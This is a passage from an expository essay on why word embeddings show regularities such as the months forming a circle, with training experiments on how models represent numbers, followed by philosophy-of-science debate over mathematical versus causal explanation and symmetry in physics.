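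To test what causes analogies, *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020) removed from the training text the sentences that contain both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". Analogies involving those pairs still worked, and the paper concluded that the co-occurrence of the paired words is not the main source of the regularity. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explained this with a model in which each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. In this model, every word in the vocabulary carries information about the attributes, so removing a few pairs changes little. Analogies also still worked in simulations that added noise and discarded 85 per cent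 of the words.

### A hidden variable for the time of year

Karkada and colleagues explain the months in a similar way, with a hidden variable $t$ that stands for the time of year. Each seasonal word $x$ has a peak time $t_x$, and its probability rises and falls around the peak:

$$P(x\mid t)=P_x\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_x)\bigr).$$

The function $g$ is the same for every word. It is symmetric, largest at the peak and averages to zero over the year. Once we know the time of year, words occur independently of each other. Averaging over the year then gives

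$$P_{xy}=P_xP_y\,\bigl(1+K(t_x-t_y)\bigr),$$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the average over the year of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$. Suppose, for example, that each word is 50 per cent more common than usual at its peak and 50 per cent less common half a year later, and follows a cosine wave in between. Two words with the same peak then appear together 12.5 per cent more often than chance predicts, and two words with opposite peaks 12.5 per cent less often. Words that peak three months apart appear together exactly as often as chance predicts.

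Cyclic symmetry follows from this model because $K$ depends only on the difference between two peaks, so it doesn't have to be assumed for the months. But the model does assume that every word has the same seasonal profile, and the argument about eigenvalues also requires the peaks to be spread evenly over the year. Real seasonal profiles differ, since "Christmas" has a much sharper peak than "cold".

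The model explains why the deletion had so little effect. As the number of seasonal words grows, the eigenvalues grow, and so do the gaps between the eigenvalues of successive pairs of waves. The deletion always changes the same 144 entries, so the Davis–Kahan bound on the distortion shrinks towards zero.

A simple case shows how quickly this happens. Let the kernel be a single once-a-year wave, and spread the twelve months and $H$ other seasonal words evenly over the year. For each of the two once-round waves, the whole matrix then reduces to a table with two rows, one for the months and one for the other words. Up to a constant factor, the deletion changes this table as follows:

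$$\begin{pmatrix}12&\sqrt{12H}\\ \sqrt{12H}&H\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&\sqrt{12H}\\ \sqrt{12H}&H\end{pmatrix}.$$

The larger eigenvalue of the second table is $\lambda=\tfrac12\bigl(H+\sqrt{H^2+48H}\bigr)$. If the embeddings keep only the wave with this eigenvalue, the months' circle shrinks to $\sqrt{\lambda H/(\lambda^2+12H)}$ of its original radius. The circle vanishes if there are no other seasonal words, and it keeps 64 per cent of its radius with ten, 91 per cent with a hundred and 99 per cent with a thousand.

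Karkada and colleagues ran small experiments of this kind. They took only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, set the months' co-occurrences with one another to zero, and computed embeddings from this 22-word table. The months, including "May", came out in the right order. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of seasonal words, the months showed no clear order. Adding more helper words improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words improved it faster than randomly chosen ones. The researchers identified seasonal words by how closely their embeddings matched the months' embeddings, so it is not very surprising that those words helped. The failure with number words is more informative, because it is the closest anyone has come to removing the circle by intervening on the statistics.

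### When either of two causes is enough

It is tempting to conclude from the deletion experiment that the months' own co-occurrences do not cause the circle, since the circle survived without them. But the inference fails whenever an effect has a backup cause. Andreas and Guenther (2022) discuss the standard example, in which two neurons both fire and either would be enough to make a third one fire. Silencing one of them changes nothing. If we first silence the other by an intervention, however, the third neuron depends entirely on the one that remains. A common interventionist solution counts each neuron as a cause for this reason. (Andreas and Guenther prefer a different solution, but they too treat both neurons as causes.)

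The months have the same structure, and experiment or proof covers most of the possible combinations:

| Months' co-occurrences with each other | Months' co-occurrences with seasonal words | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Circle in calendar order |
| Set to chance | Kept | Circle in calendar order |
| Set to chance | Absent (number words only) | No clear order |
| Kept | Absent | Circle if the months are the whole vocabulary, by the circulant proof; uncertain in a large vocabulary |

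Both kinds of co-occurrence are causes of the circle by the standard test, since each makes a difference when the other is missing. They are probably not equally important, because in a large vocabulary condition (d) might fail without the seasonal words. If so, the symmetry of the months' statistics, which is the common explanation of the circle, is the less important cause.

Both kinds of co-occurrence arise partly because people write about different things at different times of year, so intervening on this would change both. It would not remove all co-occurrence between months, because writers also put months together in phrases such as "from March to May", which have nothing to do with seasonal topics like snow or beaches. The hidden-variable model leaves these phrases out.

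Replacing every month name in the training text with a month drawn at random would almost certainly remove the circle, because all twelve months would then have the same neighbours and their points should nearly coincide. But this would remove both causes at once, the months' co-occurrences with one another and their links with the seasons. Shifting all the months within a document by the same random number of steps would be more informative. An article about skiing from December to February might then refer to May to July. The distances between months would stay the same, but their links with the seasons would disappear. If a model trained on this text still had the circle, the months' own co-occurrences would be enough to produce it. Karkada and colleagues don't report training on either kind of text, and no published study of the months appears to have done so.

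### The same text in different models

Researchers have trained models on altered text to study how the models represent numbers. The periodic features of numbers are a related case, so the results don't apply directly to the months. But the results come from real training runs in which the researchers controlled the text, the architecture and the training method.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the whole numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token (a unit of text with its own embedding) in their models. They listed the embeddings in numerical order and measured how strongly they contain waves of different periods. A wave with period 10, for example, means that the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit have something in common. Strong waves, which appear as spikes in a plot, occurred at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they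 examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, including models that are not transformers.

They also tested whether a linear classifier, called a probe, could read a number's remainder from its embedding. For period 10, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. A kappa of 85 at period 10 means the probe gets the last digit right for about 87 per cent of numbers.

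For their main experiments, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They first kept the model (a transformer) and the training method (an optimizer called Muon) fixed and changed only the data:

| Change to the training data | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to the model at once | 77.2 |
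| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible at once | 53.0 |
| Only one number visible at once | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

The spikes survived all of these changes, and even the last, which destroys all connections between a number and its surroundings, left them nearly intact. People use round numbers more than others, so the raw counts of how often each number occurs in the text have the same spikes, which is enough to explain them. None of the changes altered these frequencies, so the experiments show that the spikes don't require co-occurrence, but none of the experiments removed the spikes. The readable remainders, in contrast, depend on several kinds of co-occurrence, each of which contributes something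 when the others are limited.

The researchers then kept the text fixed and changed the model and the optimizer. Switching from Muon to AdamW, a more common optimizer, lowered the transformer's kappa at period 10 from 85.4 to 72.1. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network, also had a higher kappa with Muon (77.8 against 69.7), but Mamba-2, another recurrent network, had a higher kappa with AdamW (80.1 against 76.7). An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a kappa near zero at every period, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

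The LSTM was also smaller than the other models, with 232 million parameters against 320 million for the transformer, so that comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. More convincingly, when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, the same LSTM reached a kappa of 39 at period 10 and 85 at period 2. Reducing it from twelve layers to four had made no difference.

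### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how a model can have the spikes without the readable remainders. Group the numbers by their remainder for some period $T$, and let $\Phi_T$ be the total strength of the waves that repeat every $T$ numbers. The theorem has two parts:

1. If $\Phi_T$ is zero, no linear probe can do better than chance.
2. However large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings for which no linear probe does more than slightly better than chance.

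The spikes are thus necessary but not sufficient. The proof of the first part shows that $\Phi_T$ measures how far apart the groups' averages are, so if it is zero, all the groups have the same average. Some linear classifiers can still do better than chance in that case. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 lie at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a cut at zero classifies four of the six correctly. The claim that the spikes are necessary does hold for logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used for their linear probes, because when the averages coincide, the fitted probe ignores the embedding and gives every group the same probability.

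The proof of the second part is a construction on a line. For period 10, place each number at

$$A\times(\text{last digit})+B\times(\text{the number without its last digit}),$$

so that 347 lies at $7A+34B$. If $B$ is tiny, the numbers form ten clusters, one per last digit, and a linear probe separates them easily. If $B$ is more than nine times $A$, the points lie in ordinary numerical order, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 over and over again. The average positions of the ten groups differ by the same amounts in both cases, so $\Phi_{10}$ is the same. But a linear probe can only cut a line into at most ten stretches and give each stretch one digit. With a thousand numbers, it gets at most 10.9 per cent right.

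The LSTM failed in a similar way. When numbers were grouped by last digit, the groups had well-separated averages, but each group was spread far more in some directions than in others, and this hid the separation. Adding residual connections reduced this unevenness by a factor of eight.

These results support reading at least part of the explanation as causal. The text was identical for the transformer and the LSTM, so the statistics of the text can't explain why one has readable remainders and the other doesn't. The difference also affects later learning. When Fu and colleagues trained two of the transformers further on addition, the one that had seen normal text learned faster than the one whose numbers had been redrawn at random.

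They also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, and the results depended on how the text was divided into tokens. Long numbers are split into groups of three digits, so to add two nine-digit numbers, the model must compute each group of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000. In models trained on this task, probes read the remainders for periods 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with both optimizers. When every number fit into one token, probes could not read the remainders, and the spikes varied with the optimizer and the random start.

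Changing the number base changed the periods that models learned. Models that learned six-digit addition in base 10 had readable remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10, and models that learned it in base 15 had them for 3, 5 and 15. Models that learned it in base 16 had none, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, cannot be written as a product of smaller numbers with no common factor. Interventionists most want this kind of evidence, in which researchers change the cycle in the data and a different cycle appears in the model. A comparable test for the months would be to train a model on text with an invented ten-month calendar and check whether successive months lie 36 degrees apart instead of 30.

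Such a test is needed because numbers and months differ in two relevant ways. The spikes for numbers can come from frequencies alone, whereas frequencies cancel out of the ratio that determines the months' embeddings. Also, with a thousand numbers and only ten last digits, the numbers that share a digit can be spread widely around their average, but each position in the year has only one month. So the gap between spikes and readable groups can't arise in a word-embedding model with one vector per month. It could arise in a large language model, where "January" has a different vector in every sentence. Fu and colleagues leave months and days for future work.

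## What makes a scientific explanation mathematical rather than causal?

The experiments on numbers show that changing the text or the training procedure can change what a model represents, so both are among the causes of its representations. It doesn't follow that the explanation of the months' circle is causal, because an explanation can mention causes and still work because of the mathematics. The philosopher Marc Lange gave the best-known account of when this happens in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013). He argued that some scientific explanations work by showing that a fact about the world had to hold, with a stronger necessity than any causal law could give it. Critics have attacked his account from two sides, and the dispute continues.

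### Strawberries, bridges and a knot

In the 1970s and 1980s, several leading philosophers of science held that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. Lange's simplest counterexample is a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails however she goes about it, because 23 is not divisible by 3.

His next example is the bridges of Königsberg. In 1735, Leonhard Euler considered whether anyone could walk through the city and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The bridges joined four pieces of land, one with five bridges and the others with three each. Someone who passes through a piece of land uses up its bridges in pairs, one to arrive and one to leave. A piece of land with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends, so the walk is impossible if more than two pieces have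 an odd number. All four did in Königsberg, which is why nobody ever completed the walk.

The last example is the trefoil, the simplest knot in a closed loop of rope. Nobody has ever untied one without cutting it, because no amount of pulling and twisting in three dimensions turns a trefoil into a plain loop. Lange contrasts this with other reasons why every attempt might have failed, such as the rope being too hot to touch or people giving up too soon. If one of those were the reason, someone with gloves or more patience could succeed.

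In all three examples, people failed because success was impossible, and the impossibility doesn't come from the laws governing particular forces. Gravity could have been weaker and rope could have had a different chemistry, but 23 would still not be divisible by 3. Philosophers call this a difference in modal strength, where "modal" refers to what could or could not have been otherwise.

Lange defines a distinctively mathematical explanation as one that derives the fact being explained from facts that are more necessary than ordinary causal laws, together with facts that define the task or arrangement the question is about. The more necessary facts are mostly mathematical, but Lange also allows a few very general laws of physics, as in his double pendulum example.

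A double pendulum is a pendulum that hangs from the weight of another, with both swinging in the same vertical plane. In the simplest version, there are exactly four positions in which it will stay at rest if undisturbed, because each rod can either hang straight down or balance straight up. We can derive this by calculating the forces on the weights, which is a causal explanation.

Lange also gives a non-causal explanation. Two angles determine the pendulum's position, and each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible positions together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The potential energy is like a height at each point on this surface. On any smooth landscape of this kind, the number of valleys minus the number of saddles plus the number of peaks is zero. There must be at least one valley and one peak, so there are at least two saddles and at least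 four flat points in total. By Newton's second law, the pendulum stays at rest exactly at the flat points.

This derivation doesn't depend on which forces act on the pendulum, so it also covers double pendulums with springs or unevenly weighted rods, where the forces would have to be calculated anew in each case. It uses Newton's second law, but Lange argues that this law would have held whatever forces there had been, so it belongs to the framework within which any cause must act. In his book *Because Without Cause* (2016), he places such explanations in a wider class, explanations by constraint, which also includes the explanation of energy conservation by a symmetry of the laws of nature.

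The pendulum example also supports an argument that doesn't rely on necessity alone. Two quite different double pendulums both have at least four resting positions. Calculating the forces on each one separately would show this, but would make the agreement look like a coincidence. According to Lange, only the argument about the torus explains why they agree, because it rests on something they have in common.

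### Causes that an explanation cites but does not rely on

On Woodward's interventionist account, the number of strawberries is a cause of the mother's failure, because she would have succeeded if someone had given her one more. Lange accepts this and points out that several other theories of causation imply the same. So an explanation can cite causes and still be distinctively mathematical.

He claims that the number of strawberries helps to explain the failure because it makes success mathematically impossible, and that the fact that it is also a cause adds nothing. Since 23 isn't divisible by 3, no causal process could share the strawberries equally. This also rules out an equal division where no process does any sharing. If 23 stars belong to three constellations, the constellations can't all have the same number of stars, even though nobody distributed them.

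This limits what we can learn from an experiment about whether an explanation is mathematical or causal. An intervention that changes the outcome shows that we have found a cause, but both kinds of explanation can pass that test.

Conversely, an explanation that cites no cause can still be causal. We can explain a spacecraft's constant velocity by saying that no force acts on it, although the absence of a force is not an event that brings anything about. Lange counts an explanation as causal if it works by describing the network of causes and effects, including where causes are absent.

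An explanation can leave out causal detail and still be causal, although the philosopher Robert Batterman had suggested otherwise. "The flask cracked because the water boiled" is a causal explanation even though it doesn't identify the molecule that started the crack.

### Mathematics in an ordinary causal explanation

Most explanations in physics use mathematics, and many could not do without it. Lange's example is a long straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it, an amount $\lambda$ on each unit of length. In the system of units he uses, the strength of the electric field at a distance $r$ from the wire is $2\lambda/r$. To explain why, we add up the contributions from all the short pieces of the wire. By Coulomb's law, each contribution falls with the square of the distance. The parts that point along the wire cancel, and the rest add up to

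$$E=\frac{\lambda}{r}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,d\theta=\frac{2\lambda}{r},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of the piece and the direction of the nearest point on the wire.

The explanation needs the mathematical fact that the integral equals 2, but it is still causal because it describes how charges produce fields and how their effects combine. The field depends on the force law. If each contribution fell with the cube of the distance, the same method would give a different field, $\pi\lambda/(2r^2)$, although the mathematics would be just as necessary. By contrast, no change to any force law would help the mother share her strawberries evenly.

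Lange therefore rejects the idea that an explanation is distinctively mathematical whenever it depends essentially on a mathematical fact. He counts the usual explanations of cicadas' prime-numbered life cycles and of hexagonal honeycombs as causal because they describe natural selection, though with the help of a theorem.

### What the question takes for granted

The strawberry, bridge and knot examples all involve contingent facts, which could have been otherwise. The mother could have had 24 strawberries, and an eighth bridge between any two of Königsberg's pieces of land would have made the walk possible. If an explanation rests on such facts, one might think it can't be more necessary than they are.

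Lange answers that anyone who asks why no one has crossed this arrangement of bridges already takes the arrangement for granted. Causal laws keep the bridges standing during the walk, but they are not part of the explanation. If a bridge fell into the river before the walker reached it, the walk would no longer count as an attempt to cross those seven bridges, so the collapse would not show that Euler's explanation was wrong.

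Lange uses the same idea to reject an explanation of why planets move in (nearly) elliptical orbits. The explanation is that the distances from each point of an orbit to two fixed points always have the same sum, and any such curve is an ellipse. The mathematics is correct and the conclusion follows, but this doesn't explain the shape of the orbits, because the fact about the distances is no more necessary than a causal law and isn't part of what we mean by a planet's orbit.

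Sometimes we can't tell what a question takes for granted. The philosopher Peter Lipton asked us to imagine a photograph of many sticks thrown spinning into the air. More will be nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, because a stick can be horizontal in many directions but vertical in only one. If all directions are equally likely, half the sticks will be within 30 degrees of horizontal and only 13 per cent within 30 degrees of vertical.

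But the sticks might not point in every direction equally often. If each one turned steadily, end over end, about a horizontal axis, a third of them would be within 30 degrees of horizontal and a third within 30 degrees of vertical. The explanation thus depends on how people threw the sticks and how the air pushed them. Lange thinks whether it is mathematical or causal depends on the question. If we ask why such an even way of throwing produces such an uneven result, the answer is mathematical, because the question already includes the evenness. If we ask only why the photograph looks as it does, the answer has to include the evenness and is therefore causal.

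### Running the explanation backwards

The philosophers Carl Craver and Mark Povich object that Lange's account admits bad explanations as well as good ones. They model their objection on a well-known problem about a flagpole. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. The equation works in both directions, but only the first calculation explains its result, because the length of the shadow is not the reason for the pole's height.

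Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, reversed every one of Lange's main examples in this way. The knot is the clearest. Suppose a man called Terry has a closed loop of shoelace. Lange's explanation and its reversal are then:

- Terry can't untangle his loop, because it contains a trefoil knot, and nobody can untie a trefoil without cutting it.
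- Terry's loop doesn't contain a trefoil knot, because he untangled it, and nobody can untie a trefoil without cutting it.

Both arguments use the same theorem, and each adds one ordinary fact. So the principle that more necessary facts explain less necessary ones doesn't distinguish them, since it is equally true of both. Yet the reversed argument is not an explanation. Terry's success in untangling the loop is excellent evidence that it contained no trefoil, but it contained none because of how somebody tied it.

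In a 2018 reply, Lange appealed to his account, on which we understand the ordinary fact in a genuine distinctively mathematical explanation to be constitutive of the task or arrangement at issue, meaning that it helps make the task what it is. The presence of a trefoil knot defines the task of trying to untie it. Terry's success in untangling a loop, however, doesn't define whether the loop has a knot.

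Craver and Povich anticipated this reply. Instead of asking why Terry's loop contains no trefoil, we can ask why the loop that Terry untangled contains no trefoil. The untangling is then as much a part of the question as the trefoil was before. They saw no principled reason to count one as constitutive and the other as merely mentioned.

After Lange's reply appeared, Povich (2020) argued in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* that Lange must either exclude the reversed cases by an arbitrary stipulation or accept that tasks and arrangements have essences regardless of how anyone understands them. The second option is a strong metaphysical claim, and accepting it would mean abandoning the idea that what matters is how people understand the question.

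The objection shows that mathematics alone doesn't give an explanation its direction, but it doesn't show that Lange's examples are causal. Craver and Povich suggest that the direction comes from facts about the world. For the strawberries the relevant fact is causal, because the pile is the source of the children's portions. For the knot, they suggest that structures constrain what one can do with them, which is not obviously a causal relation. They conclude that the mathematical and the worldly are two aspects of a single explanation. Povich later argued that distinctively mathematical explanations exist, but rejected Lange's account of them.

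### Causal explanations in disguise?

In *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) make a more radical objection, arguing that such explanations depend on causal facts that the question conceals. Their main example is that at any moment, two opposite points on the equator have the same temperature. The proof is that the temperature at a point minus the temperature at the opposite point changes sign when we go halfway round the equator, so if temperature varies continuously, the difference must be zero somewhere along the way.

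Lange counts this as a distinctively mathematical explanation because it holds in any weather. But it needs temperature to be continuous. If one half of the equator were at 20 degrees and the other half at 10, with a sudden jump between them, no two opposite points would have the same temperature. Jha and colleagues cite experiments in which temperature does jump abruptly at the boundary between two materials, and whether it jumps depends on physical processes there.

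Jha and colleagues then compare this with an example that Lange counts as causal. A gas released at one point spreads out in a bell-shaped curve, and the astronomer John Herschel derived the shape from symmetry, since the gas spreads the same way in every direction. Lange calls this explanation causal because the symmetry belongs to the microscopic processes that spread the gas. Jha and colleagues reply that the continuity of temperature also belongs to microscopic processes, so the two explanations must be of the same kind.

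They do see a difference between these facts and the fixed position of Königsberg's bridges. Euler's argument would still hold if the bridges shifted by a few centimetres every few minutes. If a trefoil is cut, there is no longer a trefoil to untie, so the question no longer arises. If temperature is discontinuous, we can still ask whether two opposite points match, but the proof no longer guarantees that they do. The continuity of temperature is therefore part of what explains the match.

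They had raised a similar problem for the double pendulum. The rule about valleys, saddles and peaks requires a well-behaved energy function, and some double pendulums lack one and have fewer than four resting positions. To know whether the rule applies, we must know something about the forces.

One could answer by adding the missing conditions to the question. We could ask why opposite points match, given that temperature is continuous. Jha and colleagues think that this makes the category worthless. Consider the following series of questions:

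1. Why is 23 not divisible by 3?
2. Why can't we divide 23 objects into three equal collections without breaking any?
3. Why can't we divide 23 strawberries equally among three children?

They regard the last two as the first question with physical details added. We can do the same with the charged wire. If we put Coulomb's law and the even spread of the charge into the question, only the value of an integral remains to be explained. So either every application of mathematics becomes a distinctively mathematical explanation once we rephrase the question, or no application is one.

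Lange (2025), in *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations*, denies that his classification is inconsistent, that it makes distinctively mathematical explanations too common or too insubstantial to matter, and that it depends on underhanded changes to the explanandum. He had already said in 2018 that he roughly agreed with Craver and Povich about the flagpole. If we ask why the shadow is ten metres long, the answer is causal. If we ask why it is ten metres long given the pole, the sun, the straight path of light and so on, the explanandum becomes the conditional fact that if these conditions hold, then the shadow is ten metres long, and this fact is mathematically necessary.

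The best defence of Lange seems to be that rephrasing changes some questions much more than others. Someone who asks about the flagpole's shadow usually doesn't take it for granted that light travels in straight lines, and would learn something from being told, whereas someone who asks why nobody can cross Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once has already specified the bridges. The explanations of the shadow and the charged wire therefore count as distinctively mathematical only if we change the question, while the Königsberg explanation counts without any change.

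The test that Jha and colleagues applied to the knot also counts against their claim that the strawberry explanation has a hidden causal premise, namely that the strawberries remain whole and don't vanish. If one strawberry vanished while the mother was sharing them out, she would no longer be sharing 23 strawberries, so the question would no longer apply, just as it no longer applies when someone cuts the knot.

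Their objection works better against the temperature example. The continuity of temperature is a physical fact, and even if it failed, we could still ask why two opposite points on the actual equator have the same temperature. The explanation is therefore partly causal. Even so, the proof helps explain why such points exist on both a calm day and a stormy one. The weather on the two days has little in common, so separate causal histories would make this look like a coincidence.

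### Two explanations side by side

Defenders of causal explanation and of mathematical explanation may be answering different questions. The philosopher Mark Colyvan separated two questions about the temperatures: why there are any matching opposite points at all, and why these two points in particular match. The theorem helps to answer the first, and the weather answers the second. The same distinction applies to the mother's strawberries. Arithmetic explains why one child had to get fewer than another, but the youngest got only seven because she was last in the queue.

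Andersen (2015), in *Complements, not competitors*, generalises this. Where Jha and colleagues regard narrowing the explanandum as a trick, Andersen argues that a more precise description of it reveals a group of closely related explanations, some causal and some not, which help each other. Her example is the Lotka–Volterra equations, a simple model of a population of prey $x$ and a population of predators $y$:

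$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y.$$

The prey multiply at rate $\alpha$ and decline through predation in proportion to $\beta$. The predators die at rate $\gamma$ and increase by eating prey, in proportion to $\delta$. Both populations rise and fall in cycles.

Andersen distinguishes two ways such equations can apply to a system. We may start with a particular system, such as the pike and perch in one lake, and find that the equations describe how the fish affect each other. The equations then give causal explanations of what happens in the lake. Or we may start with the equations, work out what must be true of anything that satisfies them, and only then look for systems that do. The explanations we get this way are distinctively mathematical.

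Dividing the first equation by $x$ shows that the logarithm of the prey population changes at the rate $\alpha-\beta y$. Over a full cycle the prey return to their original number, so this rate must average zero, and the average number of predators must be $\alpha/\beta$. This holds for any system that obeys the equations, whatever the starting populations and whether or not it consists of animals. But the proof doesn't explain why these pike and perch obey the equations. That explanation is causal, and depends on the fact that pike eat perch.

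On Andersen's view, we don't need to choose one type of explanation for a whole phenomenon. But this doesn't resolve the disagreement between Lange and his critics about which facts explain a single, precisely stated explanandum, such as why the mother failed this afternoon.

### Four tests

Povich (2024), in *Rules to Infinity*, says that any theory of distinctively mathematical explanations should account for their necessity, distinguish them from ordinary uses of mathematics, and account for their direction. The arguments above suggest similar questions to ask about particular explanations. Some answers may favor a mathematical reading and others a causal one, as they do for the temperatures on the equator, and the explanation is then probably a mixture of the two.

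1. **Modal strength.** Would the explanandum still follow if the laws governing the particular causes were different? The mother's failure would, but the field of the charged wire would not.
2. **The role of the causes.** If the explanation cites causes, does it matter that they are causes? If the same conclusion would follow however the arrangement had come about, then the explanation doesn't work by describing causes.
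3. **What the question takes for granted.** If one of the conditions failed, would the question lapse, or would the question remain and the answer fail? A condition whose failure leaves the question standing belongs to the explanans, and if that condition holds for causal reasons, the explanation is at least partly causal.
4. **Reversal.** Can we exchange the explanandum with one of the facts that explain it, and still have a valid argument? If so, the mathematics doesn't settle the direction of the explanation, and we have to find what does. It may be the order of cause and effect, as with the flagpole, or the way a structure limits what anyone can do with it, as with the knot.

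## How do symmetries explain in physics, and does data symmetry explain in the same way?

Physicists often explain facts by appealing to symmetry, and philosophers have argued about what kind of explanation this is. Something is symmetric under a change if the change leaves it the same in the respect we care about. For example, an equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. The symmetric thing may be a set of forces, a collection of electrons or a law of nature, and whether the explanation is causal depends a good deal on which.

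### A balance with equal forces

If we put equal weights at the ends of a balance at rest, it stays at rest. The usual explanation is that the two sides are mirror images, so there is no reason for the balance to tip one way rather than the other. French and Saatsi (2018), in *Symmetries and Explanatory Dependencies in Physics*, argue that this explanation is causal, even though it seems to include no causes, because the symmetry is a pattern among causes.

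A force on an arm of a balance produces a torque, which is the force multiplied by its distance from the pivot. A balance at rest stays at rest exactly when the torques on the two sides are equal. We can infer rest from equal torques, or equal torques from rest, but only the first inference is explanatory. Changing a weight can tip the balance, but we can't change the torques by acting on the balance's state of rest, except by changing the forces. On the interventionist account, this asymmetry gives the explanation its direction.

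Citing the symmetry leaves out most of the causal detail. The balance stays level whether each arm carries one kilogram or fifty. Mirror symmetry is not even necessary, since one kilogram at two metres from the pivot balances two kilograms at one metre.

### A star that stops shrinking

When a star like the Sun runs out of fuel, the heat that held it up against gravity fades, and it collapses. The collapse stops when the star is about the size of the Earth, and astronomers call the remnant a white dwarf. Textbooks explain the halt by the Pauli exclusion principle, which implies that no two electrons can be in the same state. As the star shrinks, some electrons fill the low-energy states and the rest have to occupy higher ones. This creates an effective pressure that eventually balances gravity.

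The exclusion principle follows from a symmetry of electrons. Quantum mechanics describes a pair of electrons by a wave function $\psi$, whose squared size gives the probability of finding them in particular states. Exchanging two electrons only reverses its sign:

$$\psi(a,b)=-\psi(b,a).$$

Swapping two electrons changes the sign of their wavefunction $\psi$ but not its squared magnitude, so the probabilities stay the same. If both electrons are in the same state $s$, the sign change means that $\psi(s,s)=-\psi(s,s)$. Only zero equals its own negative, so the probability of finding both electrons in $s$ is zero.

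The philosopher David Lewis, whom French and Saatsi quote, denied that anything causes the star to stop collapsing. In his view, no pressure opposed the collapse, and there was no more-collapsed state for the star to enter. He still counted this as negative information about the star's causal history, namely that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse.

Bradford Skow disagreed on both points. He argued that the electrons never run out of states, because there are infinitely many at high energies however small the star is. On his account, the collapse stops at the radius where the outward pressure equals the inward pull of gravity, so the explanation is causal. He defines pressure abstractly, as a system's disposition to transfer volume to another body, so he thinks the electrons can exert pressure even though it doesn't come from any repulsive force between them.

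French and Saatsi reply that for a star of a given mass and number of electrons, the exclusion principle does make a smaller radius impossible. They also doubt that Skow's "transfer of volume" is a causal notion, and they point to cases it can't explain. For example, the energy needed to separate the sodium and chlorine in salt is a sum of four terms. Three concern the energy needed to remove an electron from sodium, the energy chlorine releases when it gains one, and the electrical attraction between the two ions. The fourth, the "Pauli repulsion", comes from the exclusion principle and doesn't correspond to any of the known forces. Skow's abstract definition of pressure doesn't apply here because this is not a statistical system like a gas.

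Part of this disagreement is about what we want to explain. Skow seems right about why the star stops at a particular radius, because this depends on the balance with gravity, and heavier white dwarfs are smaller. But a white dwarf resists gravity even after it has cooled, and we need the exclusion principle to explain why it resists at all. Nobody can switch the principle off for one star, but the theory implies that the collapse would not halt if electrons could share a state, as photons can.

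### Why energy stays constant

Physicists commonly explain energy conservation by the fact that the laws of nature are the same at all times. If gravity grew stronger every day at noon, we could raise a weight in the morning, lower it in the afternoon and gain energy.

The connection takes one line of calculation in a simple case. Let a particle of mass $m$ and speed $v$ move along a line, with potential energy $V(x,t)$ at position $x$ and time $t$. Its total energy is $E=\tfrac12mv^2+V$. By Newton's second law, $m\,dv/dt=-\partial V/\partial x$, so

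$$\frac{dE}{dt}=v\left(m\frac{dv}{dt}+\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\right)+\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}.$$

If the potential doesn't change with time, the energy is constant. But by the same calculation, if the energy is constant for every possible motion, the potential can't change with time.

In 1918, the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a general theorem of this kind. Under suitable conditions, every continuous symmetry corresponds to a quantity that stays constant. Symmetry under shifts in space corresponds to momentum, and symmetry under rotation corresponds to angular momentum. The theorem also has a converse, so it raises the same problem as the flagpole and its shadow. Harvey Brown and Peter Holland concluded that symmetries and conservation laws don't explain each other, and that both come from the equations of motion.

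Lange (2007), in *Laws and meta-laws of nature*, agrees that Noether's theorem can't show whether symmetries explain conservation laws or the reverse. But he points out that Lagrange and Hamilton were explaining conservation laws by symmetries more than eighty years before the theorem, so the explanation never depended on it. He tries to settle which explains the other by comparing how necessary symmetries and conservation laws are.

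### Constraints and coincidences

Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, develops the idea through Archimedes' principle, that a fluid pushes a submerged body upwards with a force equal to the weight of the fluid it displaces. One explanation is that pressure increases with depth, so the fluid's molecules hit the bottom of the body harder than the top. Another uses energy conservation. Suppose a force $F$ slowly raises a submerged body of mass $M_b$ by a height $d$. The body gains potential energy $M_bgd$, where $g$ is the strength of gravity. Meanwhile an equal volume of fluid, with mass $M_f$, sinks by $d$ to take its place and loses $M_fgd$. The work done must equal the net gain, so

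$$F=M_bg-M_fg.$$

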